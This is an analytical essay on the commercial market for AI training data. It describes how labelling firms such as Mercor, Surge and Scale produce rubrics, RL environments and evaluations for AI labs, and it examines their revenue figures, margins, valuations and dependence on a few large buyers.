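# Data-labelling firms and the market for AI training data

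## What labelling firms sell, and to whom

A data-labelling firm organises people to create, label or grade the material used to train AI models, and sells the result to the companies that build those models. The name dates from a time when the work was mostly tagging images and text. Today the largest firms pay lawyers, doctors, programmers and financial analysts to write exercises and mark answers. Their main customers are AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of what the firms sell is used in post-training, which aims to give a model particular skills and behaviour after it has learned from a large general body of text.

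Suppose one of these developers finds that its model writes fluent but unreliable financial analysis. When a user asks whether a company can meet its debt payments, the model misses the lease obligations in the footnotes. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, breaks an order for data to fix this kind of problem into seven steps, and the first two involve no labelling. First, the developer's staff have to describe the failure narrowly enough to test for it. Then they and the labelling firm have to agree on what a task should look like, what a good answer contains and who is competent to judge one.

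Next the firm recruits analysts. Surge AI, one of the largest sellers, does this through a subsidiary named Data Annotation, which makes applicants pass tests that resemble the job. In August 2026 it advertised $75 to $150 an hour for specialists in fields such as finance and law, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies. Each analyst writes a task based on the kind of work they know. The task consists of a set of accounts, a question about them, a reference answer, and a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a person or a model can use to score any other answer. One criterion might be "counts lease obligations as debt". *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 硅星人, reports that some tasks need 40 or 50 criteria and a few need more than 100.

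Other analysts then review the work by solving the task themselves, comparing results and discussing any differences. The firm also mixes in questions with known answers to catch careless or dishonest contributors. The lab runs its own checks and sends back tasks that fail. During training, the model attempts each accepted task many times, a second model scores every attempt against the rubric, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The lab then tests the model on tasks it kept out of training, and orders more tasks if the weakness remains.

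*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) compares the pricing of such commissioned work to consulting, with an hourly rate for the expert plus a markup for the firm that finds, coordinates and checks the experts. If an analyst spends four hours on a task and a reviewer spends one, both at $100 an hour, the labour costs $500 and the firm might bill $750.

### The goods

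Labelling firms sell several products besides financial tasks with rubrics. The oldest is the label, a category that a person attaches to an existing item, such as "spam" for an email or "stop sign" for part of a photograph. A model trained on enough labelled items learns to predict the label for new ones. Labelling is often harder than it looks. In 2022 Surge reviewed GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit comments sorted by emotion, and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. Contrary Research gives the example of a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's that was labelled as love. Surge has an interest in finding such errors because it sells more accurate labelling, but errors of this kind are easy to recognise.

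A written demonstration is a complete example of good work, such as a question with an expert's full answer. The developer uses it in supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make the expert's answer a more likely continuation of the question. This is a direct way to teach a format or a method, but the model learns to imitate whatever the expert happened to write, and the expert has to spend time writing every example in full.

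Preference comparisons are cheaper to produce because judging is quicker than writing. An annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes giving a reason. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near certainty. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers with high scores, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its weakness is that the scores reflect what people like, which may include confident errors and neat formatting.

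Developers adopted rubrics when they wanted a firmer standard than taste. Yunzhong He, who researches post-training and evaluation at the labelling firm Scale AI, explained how they work in an October 2026 interview, published by 钛媒体 as *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*. In mathematics, a program can check the final number, so a model can practise by trial and error without human help. A history essay also has right and wrong content, but every student words it differently, so a program can't match it against an answer key. At a university, the professor writes a marking guide that a teaching assistant of ordinary ability can apply. A rubric similarly puts the expert's knowledge into the criteria, so a model weaker than the one being trained can do the marking.

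Researchers differ a little on how much demand for rubrics remains. The Scale researcher sees labs asking for somewhat fewer text-only rubrics, because firms have already collected the ones that were easy to get. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher in the same interview, thinks the field has barely begun to write down experts' subjective judgement. The Scale researcher agreed that most expertise remains unwritten, and was describing a shift in what labs order this year, from tasks that involve answering questions to tasks that involve carrying out work.

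To train a model to carry out work, a lab needs an RL environment, a simulated setting where the model learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with an automatic check of whether it succeeds. An easy one might contain invoices and a copy of an expenses system, and check whether the dates and amounts match. 硅星人 describes a harder one, in which the boss leaves a message about wanting to see someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to work out who and when from chats, email and a calendar, then book the trip. The seller has to build the mailbox, calendar and booking system so that they respond to whatever the model does. It also has to restore everything to its starting state before the next attempt, and keep thousands of simultaneous attempts from interfering with one another.

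Many suppliers still deliver only a recording of one correct route, with each step marked in advance. If the model tries another route, the recording can't respond properly. Methods of checking success also vary. A program can confirm that a database entry has changed, but "email sent" is poor evidence of success if the email went to the wrong person, so many environments also include rubrics. Labs have not agreed on a standard mix of the two, but Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year.

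An evaluation also consists of tasks and a way to score them, but the developer keeps it out of training and uses it to test the model. If the test questions leak into the training data, the score measures memory. A subtler problem arises when a seller produces large amounts of data that closely resemble a public test. Training on that data raises the score but may not improve the ability the test is meant to measure. The tests themselves can also be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software repair, and 硅星人 report that of 138 tasks checked, 59.4% had substantive faults. Labelling firms publish evaluations partly as advertising, because a lab that accepts a firm's description of its model's weaknesses is a natural customer for data that would fix them. Surge maintained eight public evaluations in August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited Surge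 tests when releasing models.

Robotics developers need data that pairs what a robot's cameras see with the movements its motors should make, and the internet has no archive of this comparable to its store of text. They therefore buy egocentric video, footage from a camera worn by a person doing a task, and recordings of teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the task while the system stores its movements and camera images. The video shows how hands do the task but contains no motor commands. Teleoperation supplies the commands but ties up a robot and an operator for every minute recorded. Some of the sellers are robot companies. The Scale researcher describes firms that have invested heavily in data, have yet to earn money from their models, and now sell the data on the side.

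This range of goods built up over about two decades. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, people sorted spam and tagged pictures for small payments. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at the labelling firm Mercor, recalls that anyone diligent could do the work. Self-driving cars then created steady demand for people to mark stop signs and other objects in road images. Scale, founded in 2016, built a platform for this work called Remotasks, and later another for language models called Outlier. Surge followed in 2020. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, demand shifted to comparing and writing answers, and then to people with rare expertise, including holders of doctorates from MIT and Harvard and mathematics olympiad medallists. Several of today's large sellers began in recruitment, so they already had access to workers. Turing was placing software engineers in jobs when OpenAI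 hired it in 2022 to help train a coding model, and Handshake ran a job site for students before it entered the business in 2025.

### Four kinds of business

Labelling firms compete with one another, but they own different things, so it helps to separate them into four kinds of business. Press reports tend to treat them all as one trade.

Marketplaces such as Mercor, Handshake and micro1 supply experts. They find qualified people, vet them and place them on labs' projects. Mercor does part of the vetting with an automated interview. A marketplace's assets are its network of experts and its knowledge of which ones are good.

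**A managed service delivers finished data.** The buyer describes a need, and the firm designs the tasks, runs the workforce and is responsible for quality. Surge is the usual example, and according to Contrary Research it charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as competitors. Scale and Turing also do much of their business this way. These firms get better work from full-time employees they have trained, but can't add many of them quickly when a lab places an urgent order. Using contractors lets them expand faster, but requires much more checking.

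**Sellers of ready-made datasets or environments build them before looking for buyers.** Prime Intellect and Mechanize, which never ran a labelling business, build RL environments. A firm makes off-the-shelf data once and licenses it to several buyers, whereas it makes custom data to one buyer's specification, often for that buyer's exclusive use. With off-the-shelf data, the firm can spread the cost of expert hours and software over several sales.

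**Owners of proprietary data** hold material that others can't easily obtain, usually because it comes from running a business other than producing training data. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year. News Corp licenses its archive to OpenAI for more than $250 million over five years, and the medical company Tempus has a three-year, $200 million deal for anonymised patient and genetic records.

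Few large sellers work in only one of these categories. Surge sells off-the-shelf datasets along with its custom work, and Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments, in July 2026. Environment builders also buy from data owners. One of them, the Chinese firm Humanlaya, looks for the internal records of bankrupt companies that had about 100 people at their peak, because old emails and tickets show how an office ran. Other companies, including Labelbox and SuperAnnotate, sell software to buyers who want to organise the labelling themselves.

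The customers are far less varied than the sellers. Surge's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, along with the US Army and Air Force. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. 硅星人 reports that among Chinese developers, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have all bought more from outside suppliers this year, DeepSeek has created a job for purchasing data, and Moonshot's Kimi team rarely buys. The six leading Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms alone.

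Labelling firms hope their next customers will be ordinary companies that want AI agents for their own work. Most of Mercor's work so far has been for frontier labs, the few developers that train the strongest general models (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Brendan Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, lists large technology companies, makers of AI applications and the Fortune 500 among those now adopting what it built for the labs, in a funding announcement titled *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

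### Gross revenue, gross margin and the main sellers

In the earlier example, a task cost the firm $500 in wages and the lab paid $750 for it. The firm's gross revenue from the task is the full $750 it bills, including the part it passes on to contractors. Its gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, here $250 out of $750, or 33%. That $250 pays for engineers, offices and sales staff, and any profit comes out of it too.

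Rejected work quickly reduces the margin. If the lab rejects one task in five and the firm has to replace it unpaid, each accepted task costs $625 to produce and the margin falls to 17%. Buteau therefore thinks buyers and sellers should both focus more on the cost per accepted item than on hourly rates. An analyst at $40 an hour whose work passes can cost less than one at $12 whose work needs redoing.

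The invented 33% is realistic. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures come from a financial document obtained by the technology news site The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). So a company with a reported $2 billion in gross revenue keeps roughly $670 million before its other expenses.

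Annualized revenue can also overstate a firm's sales. Startups often quote this figure, which The Information explains is typically the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. Mercor's annualized revenue for June 2026 was $2 billion, which implies about $167 million that month. Its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, or about $102 million a month. Both figures can be right, but annualizing June's revenue means assuming that the best month so far will repeat all year, which is uncertain for a business that depends on large project orders.

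Few of the revenue figures in circulation come from published accounts, and many reach the public third-hand. Surge's $1.2 billion for 2024 comes from a 2025 *Forbes* interview with its founder, Edwin Chen, and the firm has published nothing newer. Mercor's $2 billion comes from a post by Foody in July 2026, and Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that the figure had reached $3 billion by the end of October. Two people familiar with Handshake's finances told Hornstein and Weinberg of The Information that its gross annualized revenue from AI training was nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January (*Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*).

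Valuations are even less certain. Mercor announced its valuation after months of reports about talks, but the $750 million round included purchases of employees' shares, and the company has not disclosed how much was new money. Surge has never sold shares to outside investors, so its $24 billion valuation is an estimate by *Forbes*. UniPat, a Chinese firm founded in late 2025, was still negotiating its round when Bloomberg's sources described it. 信報's *阿里據報領投前員工創辦AI評測實驗室* (2026) relays their account with the warning that the terms could change.

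| Firm | Revenue | Gross? | Valuation | Original report, or nearest to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $870 million (2024) | Not stated | $29 billion (June 2025) | Contrary Research; valuation set by Meta's purchase of 49% |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion (2024) | Not stated | $24 billion, estimate (September 2025) | *Forbes* |
| Mercor | Over $2 billion annualized (June 2026); $3 billion annualized, estimate (October 2026) | Gross | $20 billion (November 2026) | Foody; Sacra for October |
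| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion annualized, AI training only (2026) | Gross | $3.5 billion (January 2022) | The Information |
| Turing | About $300 million (reported January 2025) | Not stated | $2.2 billion (March 2025) | Reuters |
| micro1 | $500 million annualized (August 2026) | Gross | $500 million (September 2025) | Contrary Research |
| AfterQuery | – | – | $3.2 billion (September 2026) | Press reports cited by 钛媒体 |
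| UniPat | – | – | $2.5 billion, terms not final (September 2026) | Bloomberg |
| Snorkel AI | – | – | – | – |
| Appen | – | – | – | – |

The sellers include Snorkel, which began in software and has since changed its business, and Appen, an older Australian firm. Contrary Research's compilation, the fullest available, has no figures for either.

The valuations in the table can't be reliably compared. Handshake's predates its entry into this business by three years, and micro1's dates from when the firm was a fraction of its present size. Surge and Mercor are the best-documented pair, but comparing them is also difficult. Contrary Research divides valuation by revenue for both and describes the results as comparable, but its own numbers give 20 for Surge and 10 for Mercor. Mercor keeps only about a third of its revenue after paying contractors, and counting only that share raises its ratio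 to 30. Surge's figure may need the same correction, depending on how it books payments to its contractors, which it has not disclosed.

Estimates of the whole market are no better. One puts it at $2.6 billion in 2026, which is less than Mercor and Handshake together bill at their current gross pace. Another, based on the capital spending of the big American technology companies, gives $35 billion to $70 billion, but it relies on a ratio of data spending to computing spending supplied by the chief executive of Turing, which sells data. That range is too wide to be much use. Adding up the sellers in the table is cruder but probably more informative, and gives a gross total of several billion dollars a year, which is rising fast.

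### What the public record of deals leaves out

The most systematic attempt to document this trade is a research agenda by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, both of Open Data Labs. They collected deals from company announcements, regulatory filings and press reports, starting in 2020, and recorded each deal's buyer, seller, terms, any exclusivity and whether the data's original creators were paid. The appendix lists 24 major deals, only 7 of which pay the creators. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas see "persistent market fragmentation" in these deals.

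OpenAI is the buyer in five of the 24 deals, more than any other company. Some deals set a price per unit, such as $5,000 a title for books or $1 to $4 a minute for video, while others set a flat annual fee or combine cash with credits for the buyer's own services. Nearly every deal is negotiated privately between two parties, and no common price has emerged. One reason Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give is that a buyer can't judge data without seeing it, and a buyer who has seen it could have copied it.

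Measuring concentration by value would be a mistake with this list because its entries are different kinds of things. Meta's $14.3 billion stake in Scale and Salesforce's roughly $8 billion purchase of the software company Informatica are together worth more than everything else combined. The other entries include a $1.5 billion court settlement over pirated books and a free public dataset.

A more serious limitation is that only two of the list's 24 entries, Scale and Mercor, are labelling firms. For these, the list records a share purchase and an annualized revenue figure rather than orders for data. It omits Surge's nine-figure contracts with Meta and Google, although either would rank among the largest data purchases on the list. Such gaps are to be expected in a list based on public sources. Publicly traded companies have to report material income, and publishers benefit from publicizing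 that buyers will pay for their archives, but Surge works under confidentiality agreements and its recruiting site does not mention its name.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe their examples as incomplete but representative. The examples are indeed incomplete. They may be representative of the licensing of existing content, where disclosure is common, but nobody outside the labs and their suppliers can currently check whether they are representative of custom data.

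## The case that selling training data is a lasting business

Brendan Foody of Mercor and Edwin Chen of Surge argue that demand for training data will last, even if nobody needs to buy a lesson again once a model has learned it, because a better model needs harder lessons, which fewer people can teach. Foody writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. If they are right, labelling firms won't run out of work, but they will have to keep changing what they sell and whom they hire.

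### Harder work and scarcer experts

In an interview with the technology publication Every (2026), Chen described Surge as a kind of school for AI models and used mathematics as his example. A few years ago Surge worked with OpenAI on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the GPT models of the day could barely score 20%. By 2025 models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Surge has since released a test of research-level mathematics, and shortly before the interview an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. At each step fewer people could set the problems and mark the answers, because most careful graduates can write a school exercise but only a specialist can tell whether a new argument in algebraic geometry works.

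Spending can rise through such a change even if labs buy fewer tasks. Suppose a lab buys 1,000 school problems, and each takes half an hour from someone who earns $25 an hour. The labour costs $12,500. Later the lab buys only 100 problems, but each takes a researcher 20 hours at $150 an hour, so the labour costs $300,000. The founders are right only if hours per task and hourly pay together keep rising faster than the number of useful tasks falls. The most sought-after experts at Labelbox earn more than $250,000 a year on its platform, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Data Factory*, but the earnings of a few top experts are weak evidence of how many hours labs buy in total.

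In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody explained to the economist Tyler Cowen why labs can afford such rates. Cowen had seen Mercor advertise $150 an hour for a poet. Foody said that the poet teaches the model once, and the model then uses the lesson with billions of people. A thousand hours of the poet's time would cost $150,000, or about 0.015 cents for each of a billion users. Foody thinks much office work will go the same way, with a banker teaching an agent to analyse a company once instead of repeating the analysis every few weeks. He would not be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years.

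In the same interview, recorded in October 2025, Foody expected models to automate perhaps 50% or 75% of what experts do fairly quickly, but the last 25% to remain difficult for a long time. That remainder includes knowledge that nobody has written down, which is common in law, and jobs that take a person 50 or 100 hours and involve several tools and other people. Foody also expected mistakes to become harder to find, and guessed that within two or three years the legal scholar Cass Sunstein might have to probe a model for a week to catch one. Cowen thought this would happen sooner. Finding the mistake takes an expert, and Foody considered it relatively easy to write the criteria for correcting it afterwards.

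Mercor's own tests illustrate the pattern. Its first APEX test consisted of short professional tasks in banking, law, consulting and medicine. GPT-5 scored 64% on it in 2025, and Foody put the yearly improvement at 25% to 30%. At that rate, models would approach a perfect score in about two years. Mercor then released APEX-Agents, a test of longer jobs. Sacra reports that when it came out, the best agents completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks on the first attempt. But Mercor can always write a harder test, and labs will pay for training at the new level only if their customers have a use for it. That seems likely for long professional jobs and less certain for research mathematics.

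Mercor has also compared 29 AI benchmarks with a standard list of American jobs to show how much work remains. The benchmarks in Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks (about 5%). This gap probably overstates the opportunity. Mercor counts only public benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, so a job can appear to have no benchmark because models already do it well or because a lab tests it privately. Many of the occupations also involve physical work that a language model can't do.

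According to Lenny's Wisdom, a website that summarises podcast interviews, Foody thinks the market for evaluations covers only tasks that people can still do and models can't. Foody sees that market shrinking, but expects the hardest tasks to need people for years. Chen is more confident about AI, which makes it harder to argue that the business will last. Chen told Every that it seems AI will soon be able to do almost everything humans can, and could imagine AI winning a Fields Medal or a Nobel Prize within five years. Taken literally, this would remove Foody's last 25%.

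Another reason Chen expects human feedback to remain valuable is that models think differently from people, so they need outside input to keep them aimed at what people want, according to BriefRead's *No Priors Ep. 124*, a summary of a 2025 interview. Chen doesn't think ordinary users' votes are good enough for this. On public leaderboards, people spend a couple of seconds on each answer and choose the flashier one, and Chen suspects such crude scoring trained some models to put a metaphor in every sentence.

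This argument holds up better against very capable models, because a model can be more capable than its users and still be wrong about what they want. But it is a weaker reason to expect sales to grow. Chen doesn't estimate how many paid hours it takes to tell a model what people value, and the people who do it needn't be rare experts. It is also unclear whether people can judge work far beyond their own ability. In a trial with Anthropic researchers, Surge had one AI help a person evaluate another. Contrary Research considers this a response to the problem rather than a solution.

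### Why a lab would buy from outside

Even if labs will always need human judgement, they could hire the people themselves. Chen's first argument against this came from experience. *Surge* (2020), the blog post introducing Chen's company, describes a decade of waiting for labelled data at Google, Facebook and Twitter, where backlogged teams took months to deliver it every time. These companies had plenty of money and engineers, so a lack of either can't have caused the delays.

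Part of the case is that a lab's needs change quickly. It may want physicians for one project and tax lawyers for the next. According to Sacra's *Mercor Revenue Linked to Training Cycles*, Mercor can assign thousands of doctors, lawyers or PhDs to a lab's new push on reasoning, and a single project can involve more than 5,000 contractors. A lab that employed these people directly would have to find them other work or dismiss them when the project ended.

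A shared network also spreads the cost of finding good people across labs. If finding and testing a tax lawyer costs $1,000, and one lab needs that lawyer for 40 hours, the search adds $25 to each hour. If a firm places the same lawyer with four labs for 40 hours each, the search adds only $6.25. Testing is the expensive part because sign-ups are plentiful. In Sacra's *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, the interviewer mentions two million experts on the waiting list of Prolific, another seller, and asks whether anyone has vetted them. Labelbox conducts more than 2,000 AI-run interviews a day.

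Firms that sell training data can obtain some knowledge that labs can't easily get themselves. Banks, consultancies and law firms have little reason to show a lab how they work if the lab could use the information to automate their business. Mercor can hire former employees of these companies, which Sacra describes as a key part of Mercor's strategy, but it can only learn what those people are free to share.

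Finally, an independent firm can sell to competing labs. A supplier can tell from a lab's orders what the lab's models do badly, so labs have good reason to avoid a supplier partly owned by a competitor. After Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale, and Contrary Research reports that Mercor and Surge quickly took advantage. A lab's in-house operation would face the same suspicion if it tried to sell to other labs, so it would struggle to match the size of an independent network.

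I think these are good reasons for a lab to buy some data from outside.

 They leave open which firm it buys from, and how much of the price that firm gets to keep.

### Mercor's accounts

The best evidence on what a firm keeps comes from Mercor's financial documents, which The Information described in July 2026. Gross revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and "up 70% from all of last year". 茄子 restated this as growth of 70% year on year. The Information's wording implies that Mercor billed about $361 million in the whole of 2025, while 茄子's implies that it billed that much in the first half of 2025 alone.

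The $361 million must be Mercor's revenue for all of 2025, not just the first half. Sacra puts the company's annualized revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024 and $760 million at the end of 2025, so billing $361 million in six months would have required almost the December 2025 rate from January onwards. Sacra also compares the $614 million for the first half of 2026 with all of 2025. Year-on-year growth for the first half must therefore be far above 70%. If revenue rose during 2025, less than half of the $361 million came in the first six months, so revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 3.4 times as large.

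The growth was probably uneven. In July Foody posted that the annualized rate had passed $2 billion, double its level four months earlier (中财网, *Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍*, 2026). Steady growth at that pace would have brought in roughly $680 million over the half-year, about 10% more than Mercor billed. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March, which may explain some of the difference. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Mercor calls the $2 billion "annual recurring revenue". The term comes from subscription software, where customers normally renew, whereas Mercor's customers order projects. Still, June does not seem to have been a one-off. Mercor told investors to expect an annualized rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, and Sacra's estimate for October is already $3 billion.

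Because about two-thirds of this revenue goes to contractors, the $20 billion valuation is 10 times gross revenue but about 30 times gross profit. Mercor forecasts higher margins, and the table shows how much they matter if revenue stays the same.

| Gross margin | Gross profit on $2 billion | Valuation divided by gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (2025) | $540 million | 37 |
| 33% (second quarter of 2026) | $660 million | 30 |
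| 46% (forecast for 2027) | $920 million | 22 |
| 56% (forecast for 2030) | $1.12 billion | 18 |

Sacra's October estimate already brings the multiple down to about 20 at the present margin. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, stressed how quickly the valuation had doubled from $10 billion in October 2025. But Mercor's annualized revenue roughly quadrupled between the end of 2025 and October 2026, so investors are paying less per dollar of revenue than they did a year ago. Investors may doubt that the growth will last, although such multiples often fall as companies grow.

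### What the forecast margins would require

Mercor now spends about $67 of every $100 it bills on direct costs. That has to fall to $54 to meet the 2027 forecast and $44 to meet the 2030 one. Mercor could do this by raising prices, but if its costs stayed the same, a job it now sells for $100 would have to sell for $124 in 2027 and $152 in 2030. Surge's high prices suggest that some labs will pay extra for quality, but Mercor would have to persuade them to pay it more while several competitors offer similar experts.

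It could instead cut the cost of each job, by 19% for the first target and 34% for the second. But paying experts less is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are getting scarcer. Scarcity could lower the margin. If an expert's rate rises from $100 to $150 an hour and Mercor's fee stays at $50, the margin drops from 33% to 25%.

Using fewer hours is more plausible. Mercor already uses models to help catch contributors who are tired or careless, and it could use them for more of the reviewing. That would replace wages with computing costs, and Foody writes that Mercor already spends three times as much on running models as on employee salaries. Mercor hasn't published how it classifies that spending. If the spending falls outside direct costs, the gross margin could improve without much improvement in profit.

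The remaining option is to sell things that need less contractor time, such as simulated environments, off-the-shelf data and evaluations for ordinary companies. The forecasts appear to depend heavily on this. According to 茄子, Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If they provide exactly a third and that work still earns 33%, the rest has to earn 67.5% for the average to reach 56%.

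The 2027 target looks harder to reach. Mercor expects revenue from its other customers to overtake revenue from model developers by 2028. If the two were equal in 2027, the newer business would need a margin of 59% for Mercor to meet its target, and that business supplied only about 9% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor has raised its overall margin by six points since 2025 and now forecasts a further thirteen-point rise by next year. That forecast is also likely to be optimistic because it comes from fundraising material.

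### Surge's growth without investors

Surge had no investors to cover any losses. Chen started it in 2020 with "a couple million" dollars of savings, won OpenAI as a customer in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022, and says it has been profitable from nearly the first day. Contrary Research reports that in 2024 Surge brought in more revenue than Scale with 250 employees, a quarter as many as Scale had. If these figures are right, they are more persuasive than Mercor's forecasts, because Surge has already made good money from selling to labs, as Mercor hopes to do.

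But the figures are poorly sourced. *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025) repeats the *Forbes* figure of $1.2 billion for 2024. Sacra's *Surge AI* gives the same number as its own estimate of annualized revenue, which would normally mean that Surge billed less than that over the year. Sacra also lists $1 billion of funding in 2025, but Contrary Research found no completed round as of August 2026. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives revenue of $1.4 billion for 2025 without a source. That would mean growth of only 17% in a year when Mercor's annualized revenue rose about twentyfold.

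The Information reported in 2025 that Surge had overtaken Scale as the largest data-labelling firm, which is some outside support for its size, but the evidence that it is profitable comes mainly from Chen. Even if the whole account is accurate, other firms may not be able to repeat Surge's success. Benzinga's *Surge AI Quietly Hit $1B Without Outside Money* reports that the investor Kevin Zhang of Upfront Ventures attributes Surge's unusual position to enormous demand and a small group of clients willing to sign eight- or nine-figure contracts.

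### Will the growth last, and who will keep the gains?

Mercor's growth is strong evidence that labs want expert data now, but weaker evidence that demand will last for the next five years. The Information reports that Mercor's gross revenue was $10 million two years earlier, and it is hard to see why labs would increase their spending so much if the data did not help. Foody justifies paying the poet $150 an hour by arguing that a model needs each lesson only once, but this also means that Mercor has to find a new lesson to sell after every project. Sacra warns that much of Mercor's billing could disappear as quickly as it arrived if a lab pauses a training run, changes its priorities or renegotiates the price.

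Lasting demand would not guarantee lasting profits. Labs, experts and labelling firms divide the value of good training data, and a firm's share depends on how easily the other two could do without it. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in Mercor's November round, told Riley that several years of work with the labs had given Mercor "something hard to replicate". But micro1's growth suggests otherwise. It had raised only $41.6 million by August 2026, yet Contrary Research reports that its gross annualized revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Handshake's AI training business, which began in 2025, reached $1 billion in gross annualized revenue in 2026.

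Mercor's best reply is that its gross margin rose while these competitors were expanding, whereas a price war would have lowered it. But demand was growing fast enough for all of them to expand. If labs' orders level off, firms with similar networks of experts will have to compete for the same work, and Mercor has not yet had to defend its margin under those conditions.

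## The case that labelling firms depend on too few buyers

If orders do level off, the firms competing for them will have very few customers. Developers of foundation models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $559 million. On the pessimistic view, such a firm has little power over price, because each lab can take its orders elsewhere. It can also lose a large part of its income through a single lab's decision. 茄子 lists this among the risks that investors are watching.

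The usual measure is customer concentration, the share of a firm's revenue that comes from its few largest customers. Mercor's 91% instead covers a type of customer, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and younger labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The reported figures don't show how much each of them spends, which affects how much revenue a firm would lose if one left. If five customers supply 70% of a firm's revenue in equal parts, the firm would lose 14% of its revenue if one left. If one supplies 50% and the other four supply 5% each, it would lose half if the largest left.

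### How a lab's alternatives affect the price

Suppose a labelling firm can produce data that is worth 100 more to a lab than it costs the firm to make. The price determines how the two divide that surplus. If they can't agree, the lab can buy from a rival or use its own staff, which would be worth 60 to it. The firm has no other use for its experts' time, so its alternative is worth nothing.

A standard model of bargaining, the Nash solution, gives each side the value of its alternative and splits the rest equally. Here the total is 100, the lab's alternative is worth 60 and the firm's is worth nothing. That leaves 40 to split, so the firm gets 20 and the lab gets 80. If another lab offers the firm work worth 30, only 10 is left to split. The firm then gets 35, three-quarters more than before for the same data, and the first lab gets 65.

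If s is the value of the seller's alternative and b is the value of the buyer's, the seller gets 50 + (s − b)/2. A firm can therefore raise its price by finding more customers, which increases s, or by becoming harder to replace, which reduces b. Having few customers doesn't always mean low prices, since Surge charges more than its competitors while selling to much the same labs. The formula also assumes an equal split, but a lab that needs data before a training run starts may be in more of a hurry than the firm and settle for less.

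For most sellers, though, b is probably high. In Computerworld's *Meta’s $14.3B stake triggers Scale AI customer exodus*, an analyst at the research company Info-Tech said that competition from Surge, Turing and Invisible gives buyers "more leverage". Labs can also do some of the work themselves. Meta drafted engineers from its 6,500-person Applied AI unit to label data, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). The engineers rebelled, and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". In-house labelling of this kind is a worse option than a good outside supplier, but it still limits what suppliers can charge. Exclusive contracts weaken sellers further by stopping them from reselling what they have made.

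### What one departure does to profit

A firm with revenue of 100 and a gross margin of 33%, about Mercor's recent level, has 33 left after direct costs. If it spends 25 on overheads, it earns 8. If a customer that provides 30 of the revenue then leaves, the firm stops paying contractors for that customer's work, and its gross profit falls to 33% of 70, or 23.1. Its overheads are still 25, so it now loses about 2.

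Losing any customer worth more than about 24 would wipe out this firm's profit. To return to a profit of 8 without new sales, it would have to cut its overheads from 25 to about 15, which probably means dismissing people it would need to win the next customer.

The example assumes that the lost customer was as profitable as the others. A very large customer may have bargained its price down, in which case losing it reduces profit by less. If the firm earned a gross margin of only 26% on the customer worth 30, and its overall margin was still 33%, that customer contributed 7.8 to gross profit, and the firm would roughly break even without it.

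### Appen and Google

On 20 January 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending their contract after a strategic review and that all work would stop by 19 March. Google had supplied $82.8 million (30%) of Appen's $273.0 million revenue in 2023, at a gross margin of 26%. Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) says that the company had no prior knowledge of the decision.

Appen already knew that it relied too heavily on such customers. Jessica Sier reported that the big technology companies provided around 80% of its revenue, and that in May 2023, eight months before Google left, its chief executive had announced a plan to reduce this share. Several of those companies were already collecting more data themselves and spending less with Appen. In November, Appen had raised money from shareholders at 55 Australian cents a share. On the Monday after Google's notice, the price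 fell by as much as 41%, to 27 cents, according to Business News Australia.

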